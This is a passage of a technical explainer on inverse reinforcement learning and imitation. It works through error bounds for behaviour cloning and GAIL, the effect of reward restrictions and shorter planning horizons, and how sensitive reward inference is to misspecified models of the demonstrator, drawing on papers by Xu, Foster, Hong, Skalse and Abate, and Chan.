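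Suppose the true rewards are 1 for red and −1 for blue. The closest pair that the learner allows is 0 and 0, so the two sets are 1 apart. This distance is the same for every positive ε, including 0.01, where the true chance of reaching red is 50.25% and the estimate is 49.75%. When ε is tiny, the demonstrator's choice is very weak evidence about the rooms. But the requirement that left be optimal uses only the sign of the difference, so it rules out as many rewards as it would if the evidence were strong.

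The effect on the policy is much smaller. If ε = 0.01 and the learner infers that blue is better, a planner given the true environment will press right. It earns 0 on average, while the demonstrator earns 0.005. The learned reward ranks the two rooms in the wrong order, but the buttons barely differ, so the regret is tiny. The same error would cause much more regret in a building where the program could choose a room directly.

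Without the restriction, the learner could keep the correct rewards for both rooms. It would only have to add 0.0025 to the reward for pressing left and subtract 0.0025 from the reward for pressing right to offset the mistaken belief that left leads to worse rooms.

This example again has two steps, and the rewards don't change over time. In the starting state, one action gives a reward of 1 and a 1/2 chance of still being in that state for the second step. The other gives a slightly lower reward, 1 − ε/12, but raises that chance to 1/2 + ε/4. The only other state gives a reward of 1/2. The demonstrator takes the lower-reward action first, to raise its chance of staying, and the higher-reward one at the end.

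Suppose the learner estimates that the first choice lowers the chance of staying to 1/2 − ε/4. The choice at the second step shows that the other action pays at least as much. The learner can therefore explain the first choice only by concluding that the other state is at least as good, though it in fact pays half as much. The sets are at least 1/4 apart for every positive ε. If rewards could change over time, a bonus smaller than ε for the first choice, at the first step only, would explain it.

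This applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps. In an endless discounted task, the demonstrator's policy and the values V don't depend on time, so the error-propagation argument works with rewards that don't depend on time either.

**Rewards with a required margin.** Some methods, including Ng and Russell's, look for rewards that make the demonstrator's actions better than all others by at least a stated amount. Suppose the rooms from the first example now last for 100 steps after the button press, with rewards of 1 per step in red and −1 in blue. Pressing left pays 1 and leads to red 51% of the time, and pressing right pays −1 and leads to red 50% of the time. Left is then better by 2 + 0.01 × 2 × 100 = 4. If the learner requires a margin of 4 but estimates that left also leads to red 50% of the time, the rooms no longer favour either button. The button rewards alone can make a difference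 of at most 2, so no reward meets the requirement and the feasible set is empty. (The paper states the example with an estimate of 49%, but then swapping the rewards of the rooms would restore the margin. Its proof uses 50%.)

The margin example is the least worrying of the three. It requires a very long task and a margin twice as large as rewards at a single step can provide. The learner can also at least see from the empty set that something is wrong, whereas in the other two examples it gets a set that looks normal.

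All three failures have the same cause. The proof of continuity accounts for each estimation error by adjusting the reward for the affected state, action and step. A restriction rules out some of these adjustments, so the learner has to change other rewards to explain the demonstrator's choice. If those other rewards have little effect on the choice, they may have to change a lot. In the first example, a small adjustment to the button rewards would have been enough, but rewards could depend only on the state, so the learner had to change the rewards for the rooms. The same restrictions also make learning easier in one respect, since they rule out many of the rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. The 2023 paper doesn't settle which restrictions are safe in general.

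More data eventually solves the problem in the first two examples, because the estimates end up on the right side of one half. The closer the true probabilities are to a tie, the more data this takes. If both buttons lead to red exactly half the time, every pair of room rewards fits the demonstrator's choice. But the learner's estimates for the two buttons will rarely be exactly equal, and more data makes equality even less likely. Whenever the estimates differ, the learner wrongly rules out half of the possible pairs, and the two sets are 1 apart.

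## How does the loss grow with the length of the task?

When a program copies a demonstrator's actions, its loss can grow with the square of the task's length, because one wrong step may take it to a state the demonstrator never visited. The growth can be linear if the program instead learns a reward and practises until its occupancy measure (how often it takes each action in each state) matches the demonstrator's. Later work has narrowed this advantage by showing that copying often avoids quadratic growth and that errors in a learned reward can bring it back.

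### One slip on a ledge

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step along a ledge. With γ = 0.99, a demonstrator who never falls earns 100. The robot copies the demonstrator but takes a wrong step 0.1% of the time, which earns nothing and drops it to the ground, where every step earns 0. A ladder leads back up in one step. But because the demonstrator never fell, no recording shows the ladder being used, and the robot stays on the ground forever.

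The copy earns 90.9, a loss of 9.1. If it could use the ladder, the loss would be only 0.2 at the same rate of slips, because each slip would lose two steps of reward instead of all the remaining reward.

Without the ladder, the loss also grows quickly with the length of the task. Over 100 undiscounted steps the copy loses about 5, and over 200 steps about 19. Doubling the length doubles both the number of chances to slip and the average loss per slip.

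### Deriving the two growth rates

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) derives both growth rates from one chain of inequalities. Let e be the total variation distance between the copy's and the demonstrator's action probabilities, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. If both policies are deterministic, e is how often they disagree in those states.

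1. **From actions to states.** The discounted shares of time that the two policies spend in each state differ by at most e·γ/(1−γ) in total variation. To prove this, Xu, Li and Yu write the difference as γ·M·(P_copy − P_dem)·d_dem. Here d_dem is the demonstrator's state distribution, each P gives the next-state probabilities under one policy, and M adds up all later steps under the copy. From right to left, the robot starts where the demonstrator would be, takes one step differently, and then follows the copy. The later steps have a total weight of 1/(1−γ).
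2. **From states to occupancy.** Adding the disagreement about actions gives a difference between the two occupancy measures of at most e + e·γ/(1−γ) = e/(1−γ).
3. **From occupancy to return.** A policy's return is its average reward divided by 1−γ. If the occupancy measures differ by m and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the returns differ by at most 2m/(1−γ).

Copying controls e, so bounding its loss takes all three steps and gives at most 2e/(1−γ)². For a method that controls m directly, such as GAIL, the last step is enough, and the loss is at most 2m/(1−γ). GAIL controls m by having the program practise until the classifier behind the learned reward can't distinguish the program's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

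At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000 and 1/(1−γ) is 100. An error of 0.0001 therefore gives a bound of 2 for copying and 0.02 for matching occupancy.

This comparison makes occupancy matching look better than it is, because e and m are different quantities. In the ledge example, e is 0.001 but m is 0.091. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, which removes the factor of 2, so the first bound is 10 and the second is 9.1, the exact loss. Matching occupancy helps only if the program can make m much smaller than copying would. GAIL can do this because a program that practises will fall off the ledge, get a low learned reward on the ground, and eventually find the ladder. So Xu and colleagues don't claim that GAIL is better overall. In Xu, Li and Yu's 2019 version, GAIL and similar methods generally needed more than two million steps of practice to perform reasonably well, whereas copying needs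 none.

The quadratic factor is unavoidable in the worst case. In the 2020 paper's example, a single choice at the start leads permanently to a state worth 1 per step or to one worth −1. The demonstrator chooses the good state 90% of the time and the copy 85%. With γ = 0.99, the starting state accounts for only 1% of discounted time, so e is just 0.0005. The copy still loses 9.9, and the bound is 10. (The published theorem measures the error by KL divergence instead, and its bound for this example is about 295, so the example doesn't show that this version is tight.)

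The classifier has to be flexible enough to express the true reward but simple enough not to overfit a few demonstrations. If it could only give every state and action the same score, every policy would appear to match the demonstrations perfectly.

In three simulated walking and running tasks with three demonstrations each, copying fell further behind GAIL as the discount factor rose. Copying was competitive when it had many demonstrations. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, which accepted the paper, pointed out that the tests used only three discount factors and three similar tasks, and that the tasks had a fixed length while the theory covers endless ones. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for the exact growth rates.

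### When copying avoids the quadratic cost

In the ledge example, the rate of slips stayed the same as the task got longer. But longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from, which can lower that rate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this often makes the loss grow only linearly with the length of the task.

The argument is simplest when every policy is deterministic and the learner's candidate policies include the demonstrator's. The copy and the demonstrator behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree during a run is the same whether we measure it on the copy's runs or the demonstrator's. If a run can earn at most R, the copy loses on average at most R times this chance.

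Recorded runs limit this chance directly. A policy that would depart from the demonstrator on a share p of runs has a probability of only (1−p)ⁿ of agreeing with all n recordings. With |Π| candidate policies, it follows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every candidate that agrees with all the recordings has

p ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The length of the task, H, doesn't appear in this formula. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the loss grows linearly. If the whole run can earn at most 1, the loss needn't grow with H. Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound, with a constant of 8, for copies trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models.

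The result depends on the policy using the same rule, or at least the same parameters, at every step, and most neural-network policies do share parameters. With 100 states and four actions, about 1,400 runs are enough to keep p below 10% with 95% confidence, however long the task is. A learner that fits a separate rule for each of 100 steps has far more candidate rules to choose from, so it needs about 139,000 runs. With separate rules, the quadratic growth returns, and no method that relies only on recordings can avoid it.

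Randomness in the demonstrator also makes copying harder. The bound on the loss becomes of order H·√(log|Π|/n), so the number of runs needed to keep the loss below a fixed amount grows with H². Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even if it can ask the demonstrator for advice during training. The number of runs needed falls to order H if no single action changes the demonstrator's expected return by more than a fixed amount. Randomness matters for imperfect demonstrations because the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models both describe demonstrators who randomise.

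Learning a reward can't always improve on linear growth either. Foster and colleagues construct tasks where, even if the demonstrator never randomises, every imitation method loses at least on the order of H/n, including methods that know the environment. A learned reward can still help in particular tasks, such as the ledge with the ladder.

In their experiments, they scaled the rewards so that the expert earned about 1 in total. The loss from copying then did not rise with the length of the task for a simulated walker or for the Atari game Beamrider. It did rise when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex expert. In every test the copy had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

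### When the learner can't act like the demonstrator

A self-driving car may lack information that a human driver has, and a humanoid robot can't move exactly as a person does. The literature also calls this misspecification, although the mismatch here is in what the learner can do rather than in its model of the demonstrator. If the best policy available to the learner disagrees with the demonstrator on a share a of steps, Foster and colleagues' bound for ordinary copying includes a term of order R·H·a. With rewards at every step, the term becomes H²·a. More demonstrations don't reduce it.

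*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments on this case, in which the learner doesn't observe the full state of the environment. The loss from copying depended strongly on the length of the task, and the loss from DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator shows what to do in the states the learner reaches, depended on it less. Foster and colleagues found little dependence in similar tasks when the copy could represent the expert, so the paper suggests that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than limited data.

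Better training methods may not solve this problem. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the factor by which a trained policy can be worse than the best policy in the learner's class. With the usual training objective, this factor can grow in proportion to the task length H, and the paper's results suggest that no computationally efficient method is likely to do much better in the worst case.

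*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obstacle is computation more than data. Its method, STILE, compares the occupancy measures of candidate policies and has a loss bound that grows only with 1/(1−γ). But it has to compare every pair of policies, about half a trillion comparisons for a million candidates.

They also give a more practical method that learns a reward and practises from states in the demonstrations. With unlimited demonstrations, its loss is at most of order

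H·ε_Π + H²·ε_opt + H·√(log|𝓡|/k).

Here ε_opt is the policy optimisation error, |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards, and k is the number of training rounds. The important quantity is ε_Π. For each policy and reward the learner considers, there is a gap between how much the best possible changes of action would improve the policy, on average over the demonstrator's states, and how much the learner's own policies can improve it. ε_Π is the largest such gap.

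Suppose a robot on the ledge has shorter legs than the demonstrator. It can't take the same strides, but if small steps are nearly as good, ε_Π can be small and the loss from misspecification grows linearly. If the robot has no good alternative, ε_Π can be as large as H, and the loss grows quadratically again. Even with a small ε_Π, the middle term grows quadratically unless the program optimises its policy accurately. Without any condition of this kind, the number of queries a learner needs may grow exponentially with H, even if the queries reveal how good each action is for the demonstrator.

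For some robot-control tasks, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a standard bound on the copying error still allows that error to grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. For example, in an unstable system that doubles any deviation at every step, an error of one millimetre becomes about a metre after ten steps. In the paper's analysis, predicting several actions at once or predicting each action from past states reduces this growth.

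### Faster rates under regularisation

The loss depends on how fast the error falls as data accumulate, as well as on the length of the task. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a faster rate for a method related to GAIL that penalises moving the policy away from a reference policy and also penalises the squared size of the learned reward. With N demonstrations and K practice runs, the error is at most of order 1/N + 1/K, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the demonstrator randomises. Comparable methods without this analysis have worst-case bounds that fall as 1/√N and 1/√K. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much data with the faster rate, instead of a hundred times as much.

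However, the faster rate applies to an error that includes the penalties, not to the ordinary difference in return. Suppose the learner and demonstrator differ by x in how often they visit some state and action. Without a penalty, a reward of r there makes their returns differ by x·r. With a penalty of αr²/2, the measured error is largest at r = x/α, where it is only x²/(2α). With α = 1, for example, x = 0.1 gives a measured error of 0.005. A measured error of order 1/N therefore guarantees only that x is of order 1/√N, so the result doesn't contradict the slower rates for ordinary imitation. The constants in Zhou and colleagues' theorem also depend on H, so the faster rate in N doesn't remove the growth with task length.

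### Planning with a shorter horizon

A learner can also shorten the task artificially by planning with a discount factor γ̂ below the demonstrator's true one, γ₀. The earlier bound for this case took the reward error as given, but Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu also estimate that error from the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, N. With rewards between 0 and R_max, they state that the regret is, with high probability, at most

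2R_max/(1−γ̂)² · √(L/(2N)) + (γ₀ − γ̂)·R_max/((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂)).

Up to a constant, L is the logarithm of a ratio: the number of states times the number of policies that could be optimal under γ̂, divided by the allowed probability of failure.

The first term rises with γ̂ for three reasons. Each reward error counts over a longer effective horizon, which gives the factor 2/(1−γ̂) from the basic bound. The reward error can also be of order 1/(1−γ̂), because an action the demonstrator avoids may have a penalty that large. Finally, more policies can be optimal as γ̂ rises, which gives the learner more ways to overfit. The second term falls with γ̂ because the learner ignores fewer of the distant rewards that matter.

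With rewards of up to 1, γ₀ = 0.99 and L held at 10, the bound comes to:

| Planning γ̂ | Second term alone | Total, 1,000 samples | Total, 100,000 samples | Total, 10 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 104 | 91 | 90 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 404 | 85 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1,414 | 141 | 14 |

No policy can lose more than 100 in this task, and with a thousand samples the bound at the full horizon is at least 100, so it is uninformative. Setting γ̂ ≈ 0.72 minimizes the bound, but only lowers it to 98. In this example, a shorter horizon improves the bound only when there are fewer than 800,000 samples, and even the lowest bound is then above 50. The bound therefore shows why a shorter horizon might help, but it doesn't guarantee good performance in the cases where shortening the horizon improves it.

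Holding L at 10 also keeps the bound low. In an environment that Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu construct, L is about 120 with 100 states and four actions when γ̂ is close to 1. This raises the bound at the full horizon with ten million samples from 14 to 49.

One problem with the theory is that the number of possible optimal policies grows with γ̂ only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. Otherwise, any policy can be made optimal at every discount factor by a reward of 1 for its actions and 0 for all others.

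The second, more serious problem is that the proof treats the learned reward as if it were the reward in the feasible set closest to the true one. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator never randomises. Under that assumption the true reward always fits the data, so the closest reward has no error. The error arises when the learner chooses a reward from the set, and the proof doesn't cover that choice.

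The case for shorter horizons therefore depends mainly on the experiments. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu tested a version of Ng and Russell's linear-programming method and a maximum-entropy method on four tasks, using ten random environments for each task. They counted the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. Two of the tasks were grids of 100 and 225 squares with a few rewarded goals. In the other two, rewards depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other.

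With limited data, the number of wrong actions usually fell as γ̂ rose, then increased sharply as γ̂ approached the true value of 0.99. This is the U-shape that the two terms suggest. The learner could find a good γ̂ without knowing the true reward by training on 80% of the demonstrations and checking its actions against the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing γ̂ with access to the expert's action in every state.

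With L fixed, the bound favours a longer horizon when there is more data. In the experiments with the linear-programming method, however, the best γ̂ was high with very little data, fell as data increased, and then rose again. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu suggest that when demonstrations are very scarce, looking further ahead helps the learner infer what to do in nearby states that it hasn't seen.

Counting wrong actions also doesn't measure regret, because a harmless detour and a step off a ledge each count as one error. A policy with fewer errors can therefore earn less reward. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for programs that learn to operate a computer terminal from only the first part of each demonstration, and cautions that the horizon with the tightest bound may not work best in practice.

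## What happens when the demonstrator makes mistakes the learner does not expect?

If the learner's model of the demonstrator's behaviour is wrong, more demonstrations make the learner more confident in a reward that is still wrong. The size of the error depends on which mistakes the demonstrator makes and which rewards the learner considers. Some theorems guarantee that a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward, while others show that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large one. These results are compatible because they use different measures of reward error and different sets of possible rewards.

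### Statistical error and bias

Let r∞ be the reward that the learner would infer from unlimited demonstrations. The gap between the learned reward and the true one is at most the gap between the learned reward and r∞ plus the gap between r∞ and the true reward. The first is statistical error, which shrinks as data accumulate. The second is bias, which doesn't. If their largest values over all states and actions are ε_data and ε_bias, the basic regret bound splits in the same way:

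regret ≤ 2ε_data/(1−γ) + 2ε_bias/(1−γ).

Suppose the robot's demonstrator values the goal at 1 and would walk 71% of the time under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, but a habit reduces this to 60%. With unlimited data, the learner would estimate the goal's reward at 0.45, which is 0.55 too low. This bias remains however much data the learner has, while the typical statistical error falls from about 0.23 with 100 clips of a first choice to about 0.02 with 10,000, where nearly all of the remaining error is bias.

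This bias happens to be harmless because the robot still walks to a goal worth 0.45, unlike in the earlier case, where the habit reduced walking to 40%.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar split for regret itself. Its theory assumes maximum causal entropy demonstrators and counts the entropy bonus as part of the return. Up to constant factors, the regret is at most the demonstrator's own regret plus a term roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. So with enough data, the learned policy does about as well as the demonstrator.

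The theorem does not apply to the robot that loses 9 after learning from the demonstrator who walks 40% of the time and loses only 1.17. That robot fully maximises the learned reward, so it turns a slight preference for wandering into wandering forever. The theorem assumes a final policy that randomises in the way the behavioural model describes, which in the original environment would also walk about 40% of the time. It also requires that some reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.

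A demonstrator who is either more random or less random than the learner assumes can meet this requirement, because assuming the wrong level of randomness only rescales the inferred reward. The bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so the bound for a 20% mismatch is four times the bound for a 10% mismatch.

### A tiny model error with a huge effect

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies learners that choose reward parameters θ by maximum likelihood. It measures the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the demonstrator's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. If the model gives two actions a 50% probability each and the demonstrator takes one of them 57% of the time, the divergence is about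 0.01.

Their first theorem is negative. Take any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions. There is a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, but whose true parameters are far from the ones the learner infers. This holds even though each recorded action is the one that the demonstrator is most likely to take. (The published theorem puts the squared error above half of its largest possible value. That is impossible if the estimate lies in the middle of the allowed range, and the argument supports only about a quarter.)

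The proof places a spike in the demonstrator's action probabilities around each recorded action. The spikes are so narrow that they contain almost no probability in total, which keeps the divergence small. But maximum likelihood depends only on the probability density at the recorded actions, where the model is badly wrong.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Their preference depends on a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1. They prefer small numbers when θ is near 0 and large ones when it is near 1. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, sees them choose 1 once, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ are also peculiarly attracted to numbers extremely close to 1, which makes the probability density of their choices a billion times higher there.

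This demonstrator would hardly ever produce the data in the example. For a divergence of 0.01, the whole spike can contain only about 0.05% of the probability, so the demonstrator would choose a number in it about once in 2,000 attempts. The chance that several recorded actions all fall in spikes is far smaller. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial and unlikely in practice. It rules out a guarantee for every data set, but gives little information about typical ones.

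### When small model errors stay small

The positive result assumes strong log-concavity. With one parameter, this means that for every state and action, the graph of log π(a|s;θ) against θ curves downwards everywhere, with a second derivative of at most −c for some positive c. With several parameters, the same bound must hold in every direction. There is then one best estimate of θ for the data, and the likelihood drops quickly away from it.

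Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most

(2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence is averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits and only has to be small for the true reward. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would recover the true parameters from the same data, so the bound covers bias and leaves out statistical error.

With unlimited data, the proof is short:

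1. The learner picks the parameters θ̃ that minimise the average of −log π̃(a|s;θ) over the demonstrator's actions, where π̃ is the assumed model.
2. Because of the curvature, this average is higher at the true parameters θ\* by at least (c/2)·‖θ̃ − θ\*‖².
3. At θ\*, the average exceeds the demonstrator's own entropy by exactly the KL divergence. No model can get the average below that entropy, so the increase in step 2 is at most the divergence.

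(The published proof also covers finite data, but its last step averages over the actions that the demonstrator would take under the wrong reward.)

Hong and colleagues describe their bound as linear in the divergence, but it applies to the squared error, so the bound on the error itself grows with the square root of the divergence. With a divergence of 0.01 and c = 1, the error is at most √0.02, or about 0.14. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and no feature vector is longer than 1, the reward for any state and action is also off by at most about 0.14. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the basic bound on regret is then 2 × 0.14 × 100, or about 28 out of a possible 100.

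The divergence would have to be about 0.0000125 to bring the regret bound down to 1. For two equally likely actions, the learner would have to predict the demonstrator's choice probabilities to within a quarter of a percentage point.

A one-step example shows that the figure of 0.14 is realistic. Suppose a person chooses between two options with features 1 and −1. The true weight of the feature is 0, so the person doesn't care which option they get, but they pick the first 57% of the time out of habit. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers a weight of 0.14.

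Setting c = 1 is optimistic for a single choice of this kind, because the curvature is 1 only when both options are equally likely. If the person picks one option 99% of the time, the curvature is about 0.04, and the bound on the parameter error rises from 0.14 to 0.7. The same c has to hold for every reward the learner considers, so the most extreme reward determines its value.

Strong log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A learner that sees the demonstrator go up can't tell whether θ is low or high. This can happen whenever an action leads to a further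 choice, because the person may want that choice for opposite reasons.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues apply their theorem to particular biases by considering people who plan as the learner assumes, except for one mistake. With |A| actions and rewards between −R_max and R_max, they bound the KL divergence as follows.

| Mistake | Bound on the divergence | Example | Value |
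|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about where actions lead | 2·\|A\|·R_max·Δ/(1−γ)² | Δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 | 800 |
| Short-sightedness | 2·\|A\|·R_max·\|γ̃ − γ\*\|/((1−γ̃)(1−γ\*)) | γ̃ = 0.99, γ\* = 0.98 | 400 |

Here Δ is the largest total error in the person's beliefs about the next state, γ\* is the person's discount factor, and γ̃ is the one the learner assumes. The examples have four actions and R_max = 1. Both values are far too large to be useful. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 in the first example, Δ would have to be about one in eight million. The formulas show that the divergence shrinks to zero as the mistake does, but evidence that moderate mistakes are tolerable has to come from experiments.

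The first experiments used three small grids with a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, and it assumed that the demonstrators made neither mistake. Hong and colleagues calculated how often each demonstrator would visit each state, without sampling runs, so all of the error was bias. The reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences gave small errors. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

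They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning the game. The results were similar to those on the grids.

For the last test, ten people played a version of the game with a few discrete actions. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The reward error fell smoothly as the models got closer to the human policy.

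These results are encouraging but limited. Each task had only one unknown number, which leaves little room for ambiguity. In the human test, each improvement to the model also mixed in more of the exact answer. Researchers who improve a model of human behaviour can't mix in the exact answer, and they may fix one bias while leaving a more important one in place.

### Why other theorems find extreme sensitivity

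Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. Let f be the learner's model and g the demonstrator's actual behaviour. The learner's model is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f gives the same policy for one reward as g gives for another, the two rewards are at most ε apart. A learner that sees the demonstrator's policy therefore infers a reward within ε of the true one.
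2. If f gives the same policy for two rewards, they are at most ε apart, so the learner would also succeed if its model were right.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward.

Distance here means the STARC distance, rescaled to run from 0 for identical rankings of policies to 1 for opposite ones. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the standardised rewards. (The paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but rewards at a right angle are about 0.71 apart on this scale.)

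Skalse and Abate work out exactly which mistakes are tolerable under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. The demonstrator must act just as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. This includes a person who has a slightly wrong idea of the goal, or who acts more randomly or less randomly than the learner assumes. If the learner assumes an optimal demonstrator, no mistakes are tolerable when ε is small, because rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies very differently.

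**Small changes in the policy.** If the demonstrator's policy may deviate slightly from the model's prediction, no continuous model, including the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, can guarantee an error below 1, the largest possible. This is because two opposite rewards produce nearly the same behaviour when both are tiny. For example, the robot's Boltzmann-rational demonstrator walks 50.02% of the time if the goal is worth 0.001 per step, and 49.8% of the time if it is worth −0.001. A habit that reduces walking by a quarter of a percentage point can therefore reverse the learned ranking of policies.

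In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this proof relies on rewards close to zero, which people are unlikely to have. If the part of the reward that affects behaviour has both a minimum and a maximum size, very different rankings can't produce arbitrarily similar policies, although how much deviation is tolerable still depends on the task. Requiring only that all rewards have the same length doesn't guarantee this, because a reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, with only a tiny part that affects behaviour.

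If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, none of the three standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5. This mistake is hard to avoid because, as Skalse and Abate note, estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely.

In their example, a traveller can go to a destination directly or through a halfway point. The traveller's discount factor is 0.98, but the learner assumes it is 0.99. Adding 980 to the reward for entering the halfway point and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving it doesn't affect the traveller, because 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. At 0.99, however, the same change makes the detour worse by 10. Subtracting 980 and adding 1,000 instead makes the detour better by 10 at 0.99, and still doesn't affect the traveller. If the other rewards are around 1, the two sets of rewards therefore favour opposite routes at 0.99. The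 learner sees the same behaviour under both, so the rewards it infers must be far from at least one of them.

The same limit of 0.5 applies if the learner is even slightly wrong about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where trying to go right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid without slipping, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. When the two sets of dynamics are more alike, a similar example needs larger rewards for rare outcomes.

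### How the two sets of results fit together

Both sets of results can be correct because their assumptions differ. Shaping never changes how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves, so log π(a|s;θ) is flat in any direction that only adds shaping. If θ could vary in such a direction, c would have to be zero and Hong and colleagues' bound would be infinite. Their assumption therefore excludes the large, hidden rewards behind the traveller example. In their grid experiments, only the goal's value was unknown, so the learner couldn't add any shaping, and wrong beliefs about discounting and dynamics did limited damage.

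The choice of distance explains the disagreement over tiny rewards. Goals worth 0.001 and −0.001 are close in their parameters but as far apart as possible by the STARC distance. A robot that learns the wrong sign loses as much return as it possibly could, but that is only 0.009.

Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier paper for the distance it uses, for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. The first two criticisms matter most for flexible rewards, such as large neural networks, which can represent a lot of shaping. But Skalse and Abate prove results only about the worst case over all rewards. They don't estimate how often a learner would meet such a case, and they report no experiments.

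For a task with a few well-chosen unknown weights, the evidence suggests that a better model of the demonstrator usually gives a better reward. For a flexible reward, this is not guaranteed unless the learner has some other reason to rule out the problematic cases. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards, but that set must still contain the true reward.

### Biases that help

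Irrational behaviour can tell a learner more about the reward than rational behaviour if the learner knows what kind of irrationality to expect. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. In random environments with ten states and 64 possible rewards, a learner with the correct model of a person's bias often identified the reward better from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Every type of bias except loss aversion helped the learner at some strength.

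A bias helps the learner when it makes people with different goals act differently. In a simulation of cars merging into traffic, the learner had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, but those who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (lower is better) | Normalised return from a learned reward |
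|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.856 |

Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward. Guessing evenly among four rewards gives 1.386, so the learner found out almost nothing from the drivers who planned furthest ahead. (The returns come from a second learning method that produces a single estimate.)

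The benefit disappears if the learner's model of the demonstrator omits the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat every person as Boltzmann-rational, its log loss could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The learner then infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

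Log loss is especially high when a learner is confident and wrong. With 64 equally likely rewards, a learner that ignores the data has a loss of 4.2, while one that gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9. The result is therefore good evidence of overconfidence, though a policy based on the wrong reward might still perform reasonably well.

In simulations, learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did learners that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon. The simulations had only a few unknown reward values, so these results don't contradict the worst-case theorem about discount factors. The demonstrators were also simulated, and a real person may have several biases at once. A learner can also avoid modelling the mistakes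 if it has a rough estimate of the return the demonstrator lost by making them.

### Misjudging the demonstrator's options

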